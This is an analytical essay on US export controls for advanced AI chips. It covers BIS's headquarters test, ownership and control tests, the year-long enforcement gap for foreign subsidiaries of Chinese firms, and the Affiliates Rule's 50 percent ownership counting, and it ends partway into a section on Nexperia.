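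One possible meaning is the place of incorporation, which the association favored because anyone can look it up in a company register. This definition would be convenient for sellers but would defeat the purpose of the test. The foreign subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent would have a Cayman parent and could buy chips freely, and the invented Shanghai company could do the same by putting a Cayman holding company above itself.

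Another option is to go by where executives run the business. The computer maker Lenovo proposed a version of this, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). Lenovo argued that some of the controls should not apply to a company whose day-to-day operations are not directed from a restricted country, even if its ultimate parent is there. It also pointed out that multinationals increasingly have headquarters in two or more countries. Its proposal would exempt the Malaysian subsidiary from those controls once it had its own managers, even though the parent could still tell them what to do with the chips.

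Under a third meaning, the ultimate parent would be whichever company has control. The table lists the joint venture as "unclear" because the Shanghai company is its parent if the right to appoint most of the directors is enough, but not if "parent" requires a majority of the shares. A note on checking customers in the Remote Access Rule mentions control as well as ownership. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) treats this as a hint of the broader meaning, but a hint in a note is weak authority for a seller deciding whether to ship.

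However BIS defines the terms, the test will cover some companies that pose little risk. Volvo Cars is headquartered in Gothenburg and listed in Stockholm, but the Chinese group Zhejiang Geely has owned most of it since 2010. On a plain reading, Volvo needs a US license to put advanced AI chips in a Swedish data center. A license officer could approve such a sale, but would start from a presumption of denial.

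Sellers have to look beyond their direct customers. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, advise them to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of both customers and end users. BIS also left open how far sellers must go. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether a seller could rely on a customer's website or needed a signed certificate, and whether the seller had to check again later, since a head office can move without notice.

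### When the head office moves

BIS appears to have no separate rule for a company that moves its head office. The license requirement applies to an entity that "is headquartered" in a restricted country, and the present tense suggests that the test is where the company is headquartered at the time of each export. A company that has moved completely from Shanghai to Singapore would then count as a Singapore company for its next order. The clothing retailer Shein and the AI developer Manus have both moved their headquarters from China to Singapore.

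How much a company has to move depends on the missing definition of headquarters. If it means the place of incorporation, the owners exchange their shares for shares in a new holding company, which is mostly legal work. If it means the place of management, the executives have to move as well, which is slower, and some of them may quit. Neither reading requires the company to move its engineers or customers, so a group could do most of its work in China and still have its headquarters elsewhere.

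The Remote Access Rule offers some protection against this. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants data centers to find out whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons located in D:5 or Macau. That check should identify founders who stay in Shanghai and own the new Singapore company, but it may find nothing if they move to Singapore too. Moving to the United States would help them even more, because companies headquartered there are exempt from the license requirement for the five new countries. The undefined word "headquartered" therefore affects both who needs a license and who gets an exemption.

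The opposite problem arises when a company from a restricted country buys one that already owns chips. Suppose a Singapore company buys 1,000 chips lawfully, and a Shanghai company then buys the Singapore company. The chips stay in the same building with the same legal owner, so it is hard to say that anyone has exported or transferred them. The November rule addresses part of this problem by requiring a data center to get BIS's permission if it starts supplying large amounts of compute to a restricted company after the original sale.

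### Ownership and control

An ownership test uses ownership percentages instead of the location of a headquarters, and it can cover cases that a headquarters test may miss. If three Chinese companies each own a third of a data center in Dubai, none of them is its parent, but an ownership test that adds up their shares covers the data center.

The 50 percent ownership test is burdensome to apply. The law firm Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that a seller cannot comply without information on every owner in the chain. Companies also know exactly how much ownership they must give up to avoid the test. A parent with 50 percent can sell a small block of shares and keep its influence through a contract. The Affiliates Rule would not automatically cover a company that listed parties control only through board seats or management rights,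 according to the National Law Review (2026). The test can also bind the wrong company, such as one whose Chinese investor owns half the shares but has no vote.

A control test is meant to cover the joint venture and the spin-off. Control can come from the right to appoint directors, a veto over the budget, a large loan, or a contract to manage the business, so no single threshold can capture it. Whether the test should cover the spin-off depends on the details of the sale. If the new owner borrowed the money from the Shanghai company and needs its consent to resell, the sale was probably a disguise. If he paid with his own money and kept the managers because they know the business, it was an ordinary sale, and a control test that covered it would punish him for keeping experienced managers.

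Little of this evidence is public, and the buyer has most of it. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that if it used control to identify the ultimate parent, it should publish specific criteria. Criteria would help sellers, but they would also show companies what to avoid, much as a percentage threshold does. A control test is harder to escape in substance than a percentage threshold, because a company would have to give up its say over the chips, though hiding that say would be much easier than giving it up.

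US rules do depend on who controls a company in cases where someone can check. For the case-by-case sales to China that BIS has allowed since January 2026, the laboratory that tests the chips cannot be controlled by an entity headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Enforcing this means investigating a few laboratories that want the work and so have reason to cooperate, which is a much smaller job than investigating every buyer of AI chips in the world.

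The Remote Access Rule is less clear because its license requirement uses the headquarters wording, but its instructions for checking customers also mention control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) summarizes the rule as covering companies that people or entities in restricted countries own or control, which is broader than the license requirement. A seller who learns that the spin-off's managers take orders from Shanghai has found a warning sign, but might not be able to say which provision requires a license. Many sellers will refuse the sale to be safe, so the rule may work as a control test in practice even though BIS has not decided that it should.

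Ownership is a better trigger for a license requirement than control, because sellers and officials can agree on whether a company exceeds the ownership limit. Control is better suited to investigations, in the minority of cases where a stake just under the limit or a recent sale looks suspicious.

### Who uses the compute

The independent data center in Japan needs a license only under the use test. Its owners have no connection with China, but the Shanghai company can train a model there without owning any of the business. Ownership matters only when it lets someone use the chips, so a use test comes closest to the purpose of the control.

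The US version covers data centers that supply a restricted company with compute above a set threshold. Holland & Knight explains that a customer from an unrestricted country also counts if it uses the compute to train models for a restricted company or to supply models to one. Otherwise, the Shanghai company could hire a Singapore contractor to rent the chips and deliver the finished model. The rule may also cover a data center in Japan because a French developer that rents there licenses its model to a Chinese carmaker, even if the developer has no other dealings with China. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

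Use is also the fact that changes most easily. A company can escape the use test by renting through a new customer account, while escaping the headquarters test requires it to set up or sell something. The chip seller cannot see this, and the data center's operator may not either. If the operator will not or cannot disclose enough about its customers, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. That gives sellers a strong reason to ask, but an honest operator can still pass on a customer's false answer.

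### A license for every buyer

A government could also require a license whoever the buyer is, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. Under a headquarters test, a seller who fails to discover a buyer's Chinese parent ships the chips, but a worldwide requirement holds the sale until an official approves it. The joint venture and the spin-off would both have had to apply for a license, and officials could have refused approval without seeing the contracts that a seller has no power to demand. Officials would have weighed the destination, the amount of compute and the security measures the buyer accepted, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

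Officials could not have examined every sale carefully, so the rule had exceptions, and these again depended on who the buyer was. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that 18 allies and partners were exempt, that companies headquartered outside the embargoed countries could apply for standing permission to build data centers, and that an exception for chip manufacturers excluded any company with a D:5 or Macau parent. Each of these exceptions needed a definition of "headquartered" as much as the present rules do.

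Small orders were exempt too. Any one recipient could receive chips with an aggregate TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. The 1,000 B200s that the Shanghai company wants come to 36 million. Two recipients could have split that order if neither revealed its connection to Shanghai, so a per-company limit depends on the seller knowing which companies are connected.

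Countries that were neither embargoed nor among the 18 would have borne most of the burden. Buyers in countries such as Poland and Switzerland would have needed permission for large orders, and many countries faced a national cap above which approval was no longer presumed. The Semiconductor Industry Association had already warned that the narrower 2023 rules were driving foreign customers they did not cover to non-US suppliers, to avoid delay and uncertainty. The association represents US chipmakers, which make more than 80 percent of their sales abroad, and customers had few other places to buy advanced AI chips while they were scarce. But its warning applies more strongly to a rule that makes every foreign customer a possible applicant. The size of the effect is unknown because BIS never enforced the rule.

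The November 2026 rule takes a middle course, requiring a license for five countries and applying a use test to data centers everywhere. It spares most allied buyers an application, but it also lets them order through companies whose owners nobody has examined, as long as the seller has no reason for suspicion. If such purchases shift to countries that are still exempt, the Secretary of Commerce can add those countries to the five, and each addition would bring the rule closer to the worldwide license requirement it formally rescinded.

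## Stopping purchases by foreign subsidiaries

When the headquarters test took effect on November 17, 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a US license to buy advanced AI chips. But for about a year starting in May 2025, sellers could not be sure that the test still applied to the most powerful chips, because BIS had moved it to another section of its regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule and then announced that it would not enforce that rule.

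### How the test moved

BIS groups its license requirements by what triggers them. Part 742 of its regulations mostly covers items and destinations, and part 744 covers who receives an item and how they use it. The 2023 rule put the headquarters test in part 744, as section 744.23(a)(3). There, it applied to a seller only if the seller had "knowledge" of where the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. The test covered two groups of chips, marked .a and .b in the regulations. The .a group includes Nvidia's H100 and B200, and the .b chips are less powerful.

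The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the gaps that the Diffusion Rule mostly closed. A company outside China with no Chinese owner could buy the chips in most countries without a license, then pass them to a firm such as Huawei or rent them out to one. The headquarters test did little to stop such a company, so BIS required a license everywhere. Even the exception for 18 allied countries applied only to buyers whose headquarters and parents were also in those countries.

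Once every sale of a .a chip needed a license, a separate headquarters test for those chips was redundant. BIS removed them from section 744.23 and merged the test into the new worldwide requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). The .b chips remained in section 744.23.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. Some AI companies had supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS had no replacement ready and published none until the formal rescission in November 2026.

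| Period | Where the headquarters test for .a chips stood | BIS's position on enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2025 | Section 744.23(a)(3), on its own | Enforced |
| January to May 2025 | Section 742.6, inside the worldwide license requirement | Compliance due on May 15 |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | The same | Disputed |
| May to November 2026 | The same | Enforced |
| Since November 19, 2026 | Section 744.23(a)(3) again | Enforced |

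The gap was overstated in some accounts. A destination-based license requirement that predated the AI Diffusion Rule already covered most of the Middle East, so a Chinese subsidiary there needed a license whether or not the headquarters test had lapsed. It was unclear whether Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Japan needed one. If the test had lapsed, a Chinese subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur needed a license for a weaker .b chip but not for a B200.

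### The May 2026 guidance

On Sunday, May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement was still in force for .a chips bought by subsidiaries abroad. Freifeld and Potkin (2026) report for Reuters that an unsigned paper dated the previous Friday had been going around Washington, claiming that "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS did not mention the paper and said only that it had received questions about the requirement.

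According to the rest of the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, the requirement continued under section 742.6 for every destination outside the United States. The requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule applied only to sales to other companies. The Bureau wrote that exporters "should continue to seek" licenses, which implies that they had already been doing so.

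The guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips already in place, provided their activities otherwise comply with the export rules. This applies "until further notice from BIS". The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that BIS does not define a bona fide operator, and that the term could cover several kinds of company. It might include a Chinese group's own subsidiary.

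A server with encryption features can fall in an export category for encryption products, where a ".z" entry marks the models that contain advanced AI chips. The guidance covers those models too, according to an answer BIS added on June 17 to its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026). Otherwise, a subsidiary could have bought the same B200s by ordering them in a server with a different category number.

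Baker McKenzie notes that lawyers have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. The answer affects how the controls apply to a joint venture owned half by a Chinese group and half by a Malaysian one. BIS left the question open, and its guidance uses the plural "ultimate parent companies" at one point.

### Whether the purchases were lawful

A BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who works on technology and national security, wrote the same day that the loophole had let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license, and that they had done so "very likely at scale". The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that some administration officials feared the purchases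 had been legal.

The disagreement is over what BIS promised in May 2025. BIS later said it had promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements". That promise would not have covered the headquarters test, which was not new. But Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a summary lawyers wrote at the time, reports that Kessler told enforcement staff simply not to enforce the rule. For .a chips, the test by then existed only in the license requirement that the rule had created. A buyer's lawyer could therefore compare the regulations with the announcement and conclude that nothing enforceable was left.

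BIS has the stronger argument, partly because lawyers read the rules the same way before anyone had a stake in the dispute. The same May 2025 analysis on Mondaq said that the older controls remained in effect, including the requirement for companies anywhere with a parent in China. The other Mondaq article from that month also described the earlier chip rules as unaffected. A seller who took advice in the week of the announcement could therefore have got the answer that BIS gave a year later. The odd result with the .b chips also supports BIS, since no official would have wanted to free the stronger chips and keep the weaker ones under license.

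Calling these sales "legal" is also imprecise, because a written rule still forbade them. BIS had promised not to enforce the worldwide requirement, but it stayed in the regulations until November 2026. Baker McKenzie reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found shortly before the guidance that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress needed to put its non-enforcement policy into effect. On the strictest view, the worldwide requirement had therefore bound everyone all along. Baker McKenzie does not think this changes anything for companies that followed the older rules, but the finding weakens the claim that purchases by Chinese subsidiaries had become lawful.

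The critics have a stronger case about what happened in practice. Even Crowell & Moring, a law firm that accepts BIS's reading, describes uncertainty in the trade about whether the old control had been suspended. BIS could have ended that uncertainty in a few sentences but left it for more than a year. Members of both parties objected. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said that the failure to update the rules "may have inadvertently allowed" the best US chips to reach Chinese companies, and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised the administration for acting but also called the gap a loophole. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), he defends the headquarters test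 by arguing that a Chinese company is subject to China's national security laws wherever it operates.

Nvidia maintains that a Commerce Department letter had already put it under the license requirement. If so, BIS had privately told the largest seller something it had not told the public. Such a letter binds the company that receives it, but other companies build Nvidia's chips into servers and resell them, and it is not public whether they also received letters. AMD, the other large US supplier, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

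In a letter of July 17, 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren requested, by August 7, every letter or advisory opinion since May 13, 2025 that told a company whether it needed a license to sell to Chinese-headquartered buyers abroad. Letters to server makers from the summer of 2025 would make BIS's account hard to dispute, while a year without any would suggest that officials had overlooked the problem. Warren will chair the committee from January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, and will then have more ways to get an answer.

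### "Hundreds of thousands" of chips

Nearly every account of the episode includes the claim that hundreds of thousands of chips reached Chinese companies through the gap. The claim comes from one sentence in Freifeld and Potkin's report. They write that the number is unclear, but that one chip industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge" put it in the hundreds of thousands. They do not name the source or explain the basis for the estimate.

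The estimate came to look better supported as others repeated it. Asia Times attributes it to "industry estimates cited by Reuters", in the plural. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) credits the South China Morning Post, which makes it look like a second newspaper's finding. It also gives the figure in servers rather than chips. An Nvidia server commonly holds eight chips, so this change could multiply the quantity eightfold. The article's wording is otherwise so close to that of the Reuters report that both almost certainly rely on one source.

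Even taken at face value, the phrase is vague and could mean 200,000 chips or 900,000. If all were B200s, they would equal between roughly 70 percent and more than three times IFP's forecast of China's own production in 2026. Some may have been older or weaker models, which would lower both figures.

Spending gives a rough check on the 300,000 estimate. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US lawmakers have questioned over its Chinese links, bought more than $4.8 billion of advanced Nvidia chips from June 2024 on, according to The Straits Times. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that is about 120,000 chips in a little over two years. Buying 300,000 chips in a single year would cost some $12 billion, about six times Megaspeed's average annual spending. China's largest internet companies could together afford that. Purchases on that scale would also appear in the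 order books of a handful of server makers, so BIS could check the estimate by asking them.

The buyers have not been identified. The Next Web mentions Alibaba, and McGuire a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia, but only as examples of companies that could have used the gap. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Lutnick in November 2026 citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Yeni Safak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*. Companies can train models on rented chips, so the reports are weak evidence that subsidiaries bought them. Megaspeed is also a poor example, because it began buying almost a year before the gap opened. Cantwell also cited reports that the Commerce Department had suspended an investigation of Megaspeed in 2025, although the Justice Department had asked to take over the case as a criminal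 matter.

If, as BIS maintains, the requirement never lapsed, every unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary that year violated it, and there should be cases to bring. The guidance instead points companies to voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violations in the hope of a lower penalty. A seller deciding whether to come forward has to weigh that against a decent defense, that BIS had told the public it was not enforcing the provision. Any penalty case would test that defense in front of a judge, which may be one reason for BIS to prefer disclosures.

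The evidence indicates that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had a plausible way to buy the chips for a year, and that some probably used it. The number of chips they bought is one person's guess. It is reasonable to use that guess to estimate the possible effects of such a gap, but the resulting estimate is not a measurement.

### Writing a test that survives

The simplest lesson is to keep an old requirement until its replacement is working. If BIS had kept the .a chips in section 744.23 when it added the worldwide requirement, some sales would have needed a license for two reasons, which is harmless. Dropping the new rule would then have left the old one in force. BIS could also have written into the AI Diffusion Rule that the headquarters test would continue if the rest of the rule no longer applied.

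The May 2025 announcement needed to be written as carefully as the rule. When officials promise not to enforce a requirement, they should list by section number what they will still enforce, because sellers load section numbers into their compliance software. Other requirements can also depend on the one that officials withdraw. The rule on orders placed with chip factories had also relied on the worldwide license requirement, and Warren complains in a letter that the May and June documents did nothing to restore it.

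Moving a test to a different section of the rules can make it stricter even if its wording stays the same. Hogan Lovells notes that section 742.6 imposes strict liability, so a seller who ships to a Chinese-owned buyer breaks the rule even if the buyer hid its parent. BIS wrote that the 2023 requirement had simply continued, but it had become stricter, because the 2023 version required the seller to have knowledge. Strict liability gives sellers a reason to investigate, but it also punishes those who investigated properly and were deceived. BIS might have good reasons to choose either standard, but the change seems to have been a side effect of moving the test. Holland & Knight describes the November 2026 rule as putting the test back in section 744.23(a)(3), which required knowledge in its 2023 form.

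In the November rule, BIS also wrote that the test, which applies to chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, "is not, and has never been limited" to the company that receives them. It covers a sale in which a restricted company is the purchaser "directly or indirectly", or is the main remote user of the data center. So if a Singapore trading firm takes delivery of servers that a Shanghai company paid for, the sale needs a license, and according to BIS it always did. BIS again told violators to disclose their violations. The National Law Review objects that this interpretation makes the rule retroactive.

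Reading "for" to cover purchasers is natural and sensible, since otherwise a buyer could avoid the test by putting a different name on the delivery note. The problem is that twice in six months BIS announced what a rule meant by saying it had always meant that. This invites sellers who made an honest mistake to confess, while a competitor who stayed silent loses nothing. Lawyers will also learn to give less weight to BIS's silence. A change that applied from a stated date, with a separate decision about old sales, would have been clearer and easier to defend.

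### Chips already abroad

A stricter rule stops new purchases, but chips that a subsidiary has already installed will keep running for years. The government has to decide whether to leave them alone, license their use, or cut off the services that keep them working.

The legal starting point is General Prohibition Ten, which bars anyone from using, storing, selling, financing or servicing an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in supplying it. If the unlicensed sales of 2025 and 2026 were violations, the provision exposes the subsidiary, its landlord, its lender and the engineer who replaces a failed part to liability. BIS has been willing to use the provision broadly. In May 2025 it warned companies worldwide that merely using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked a violation, because Huawei's suppliers had probably made them without the required licenses.

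BIS chose to leave the Nvidia chips alone. This was fair to operators who had relied on its announcement, and to unrelated customers who share the same machines. It also spared BIS from proving that the original sales were unlawful. But it let the parent companies keep using all of the chips, however many there were. It may also encourage buyers to order while a rule is in doubt, because they can expect to keep what they get. BIS limited the concession with the words "until further notice", so operators have been warned that it could end.

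Licensing the use of installed chips is the middle option, and the November rule moves toward it. According to WilmerHale, a data center that already supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau must get a license to continue within 90 days of the rule taking effect, which means by February 17, 2027. A data center that starts supplying them later also needs permission, so chips already installed can need a new authorization without being moved, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. The rule appears to cover a subsidiary in Malaysia that lets its parent in Shenzhen run large jobs on its servers.

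Such a license would need different terms from US licenses for the Middle East, which usually forbid any physical or remote access by Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Mondaq's May 2025 analysis. That condition makes no sense for a data center that such a company owns. BIS could instead cap the compute that the parent may use, require a record of who trains what, or give the subsidiary a period in which to sell the chips to an unrestricted owner. The license requirement also has a legal weakness. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition these licenses would lift and does not define "significant", so a well-advised subsidiary might risk not applying.

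Cutting off servicing would hurt more, because large clusters need replacement parts, repairs and software updates, and US companies or their partners supply many of these. Freifeld and Potkin noted that the May guidance did not require a cutoff. As a first step, a cutoff has serious faults. General Prohibition Ten applies only to items that someone supplied unlawfully, and only to people who know that, so a general cutoff would depend on BIS winning the argument about the gap year. It would also take effect gradually, because an operator can strip one rack to repair another. Unrelated tenants would lose service along with the Chinese parent, and Chinese buyers would have one more reason to prefer Huawei.

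Licensing is the best of these options because BIS can regulate how the chips are used in 2027 without having to show that their purchase in 2025 was illegal. The threat to cut off servicing then becomes useful as a penalty for operators who ignore the deadline, since they would be breaking a clear rule. BIS would need to know where the chips are, which it could learn from shipping records held by the sellers it has been asking to report themselves.

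## Extending listings to companies that listed firms own

The headquarters test covers every company based in a restricted country, but only for advanced AI chips. BIS can use an Entity List entry to cut a single company off from much more, often every item under US export rules, including ordinary processors and spare parts. Until September 2025, though, that company's subsidiaries could usually keep buying these items.

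### Why a listing stopped at the parent

Under the "legally distinct" standard, BIS used to apply a listing only to the named company and any part of it that was not a separate legal entity. The listing covered a branch office trading under a different name, but not a parent company, a sister company or a separately registered subsidiary, however closely the listed company controlled that subsidiary.

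The standard has an exception for fronts. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which BIS last revised on the day it suspended the Affiliates Rule, a subsidiary that acts as an agent, front or shell for a listed company is probably breaking General Prohibition Ten and other provisions. BIS has to show that the goods were meant for the listed company, which is much harder than showing who owns the buyer. A subsidiary that keeps the goods for its own business is not acting as a front.

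BIS has been unclear about branches abroad. When it issued the Affiliates Rule, it wrote that the Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company had been outside the listing until then. But the revised FAQs say that branches are by definition part of the listed company, and that a listing applies wherever the company is. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* implies that the point about foreign offices is not in the regulations themselves, and invites readers to write in if they find it there.

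BIS had to list a subsidiary by name to restrict it under this standard. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whether to add a company by majority vote. It needs "specific and articulable facts" showing that the company acts against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS then publishes a rule naming the company. Taking a company off the list requires a unanimous vote.

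Inspur Group, a Chinese company, is one of the world's largest server makers. BIS listed the parent in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, until March 2025. In between, suppliers could sell the subsidiaries goods that they had to refuse the parent, as long as no other control applied. The gap was narrower for advanced AI chips, because sales to China already needed a license. But the Taiwanese subsidiary could have bought H100s for the first eight months, until the headquarters test took effect. Even after the 2025 listings, the group could register a new subsidiary that was not on the list.

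Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) calls this a "whack-a-mole" problem, and BIS abandoned the standard partly because of it.

### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

Under the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2025), a foreign company takes on Entity List restrictions if

(shares held by listed companies) + (shares held by companies the rule already covers) ≥ 50 percent

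Stakes of 30 and 20 percent held by two listed companies are therefore enough to extend the restrictions to a company, even if the two owners are otherwise unrelated. BIS also combines stakes across lists, counting those held by companies on the Entity List, companies on its list of military end users, and parties under certain Treasury sanctions.

The second term in the formula extends coverage down a chain of ownership. In BIS's example, listed company A owns 35 percent of company C, listed company B owns 15 percent, and C owns half of D. The rule covers C because the two stakes add up to 50 percent. It then treats C as listed, so it also covers D, although A and B together have only a 25 percent economic interest in D.

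Lawyers call this the "light switch" principle, because a company's ownership counts in full or not at all. The principle can produce strange results. Suppose a listed company in Shanghai owns a stake in a Hong Kong holding company, which owns a stake in a Singapore firm, which owns a data center company in Japan. The listed company's real share of the data center is the product of the ownership percentages along the chain, plus any share it holds by another route.

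| Who owns what | Listed companies' real share of the data center | Does the rule cover the data center? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent at each of the three steps | 12.5% | Yes |
| Two listed companies hold 30 and 20 percent of the holding company; 100 percent at the other two steps | 50% | Yes |
| 49 percent of the holding company; 100 percent at the other two steps | 49% | No |
| 49 percent of the holding company, which owns 60 percent of the Singapore firm; the listed company owns the other 40 percent directly; the Singapore firm owns all of the data center | 69.4% | Probably not |

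In the last row, the real share is 0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.694. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) explains that the Treasury would disregard the holding company, because 49 percent is below the 50 percent threshold, and would count only the direct 40 percent. The firm expects BIS to do the same, though BIS has not explicitly adopted this part of the Treasury's approach, and the words "directly or indirectly" in the rule leave room to argue otherwise. The third row is probably more useful to a company that wants to escape the rule, because a group that owns a whole chain can sell 51 percent of the top holding company, and the rule then no longer covers anything beneath it.

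If a company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company. In an example from Cleary Trade Watch, a listed military end user owns 45 percent of a company and an Entity List firm owns 10 percent. If the 10 percent owner's restrictions are broader, they apply to the whole company. Once listed owners together reach the threshold, even a tiny stake held by certain Huawei companies can bring foreign-made goods under US license requirements.

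The rule does not cover companies in the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export. It therefore leaves out Aivres, a US server maker whose parent is reportedly one-third owned by Inspur. Aivres would still need to comply with export rules when it ships servers abroad.

BIS's Red Flag 29 also requires a seller who knows that a listed company owns part of a foreign buyer to find out how much it owns. A seller that cannot find out must get a license or qualify for an exception before shipping. If BIS discovers that the stake is below 50 percent, it returns the license application. ArentFox Schiff asks what happens when BIS cannot determine the percentage either. Sellers are strictly liable once the stake reaches 50 percent. For a smaller stake, or for shared directors, BIS expects extra checks but does not automatically require a license.

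The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) predicted that the rule would bring 245 more license applications a year, or about 120 hours of paperwork at its estimate of 29.4 minutes per form. Gibson Dunn thinks the rule restricts thousands, and perhaps tens of thousands, of additional companies. Part of the difference arises because BIS (2025) generally presumes that it will deny applications, so most suppliers would drop the customer without applying. The 120 hours also exclude the work of tracing owners, which every seller has to do before it knows whether it needs a license. Gibson Dunn adds that sellers lack the classified intelligence and embassy reports that BIS can use.

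### The Treasury's version

BIS took its 50 percent threshold from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury that runs financial sanctions. Sanctions freeze all property in which a sanctioned person has an interest, and OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) treats a company as the property of sanctioned persons if they own half or more of it. With that guidance, OFAC also began adding up the stakes of several sanctioned owners.

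BIS wants to stop diversion, and half ownership is a less natural measure of that risk, because a company can pass chips to a shareholder with 20 percent as easily as to one with 60. BIS chose the threshold largely because exporters already screened for it, and argued that this experience would ease the transition. Gibson Dunn accepts that large exporters have the systems in place but expects much more work, particularly for small firms that had relied on the government's free screening list, which would no longer include every restricted company.

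The BIS rule is stricter in some respects than the OFAC rule it is modeled on. If a company were owned 20 percent by an Entity List firm, 20 percent by a listed military end user, and 10 percent by a sanctioned person, OFAC would count only the 10 percent, while BIS would add all three stakes and apply the restrictions of each owner. The BIS rule could also block a sale that OFAC had specifically permitted. But OFAC's rule covers companies in the United States, and some OFAC programs, such as those for Cuba and Sudan in 2014, have covered control as well as ownership.

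### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025. On October 9, China's Ministry of Commerce announced much broader controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. In principle, the ministry would refuse exports of rare earths to companies on its control and watch lists, and to affiliates at least 50 percent owned by those companies. A European manufacturer could have lost its supply because China had listed its American parent, much as the Affiliates Rule could cut off supplies to a European subsidiary of a listed Chinese company.

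It is hard to judge how much the US rule provoked the Chinese one, since Washington took other steps against China that autumn, including port fees on Chinese ships. But at a summit in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, the two governments agreed to suspend both rules together, according to Mondaq. BIS made the suspension official on November 10.

The bargain was with China, but BIS suspended the whole rule, so affiliates of listed companies from other countries also benefited, as Egan, Fisch and colleagues point out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. A foreign subsidiary of a listed Russian firm, for example, gained from a deal over Chinese minerals unless Treasury sanctions covered it separately. In its Federal Register suspension notice (2025), BIS wrote the rule's return into the regulations, so that it would come back in November 2026 without any further decision.

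The rule remained suspended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in September 2026 that the truce would last two more months. On November 5, four days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which extends the suspension through January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension and wrote that it had still not considered the public comments on the rule, more than a year after collecting them. China likewise extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 US companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

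While the suspension lasts, the legally distinct standard applies again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. That looks mistaken, because the suspension covers the part of the regulations where BIS had placed the red flag. Older guidance still calls for care with affiliates of listed companies, but the duty to determine the percentage of ownership or apply for a license appears to be suspended.

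The National Law Review expects the rule to remain a negotiating tool. It suited that purpose because it affected so many Chinese companies at once and BIS could suspend it with a short notice. Those same features make it unreliable as a control. A listed company that knows the rule may return on a given date has time to stock up through its subsidiaries, or to sell its majority stakes in them.

### Nexperia

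Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. BIS put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. The listing did not cover Nexperia because it was legally distinct, but the Affiliates Rule would have extended the listing to it.

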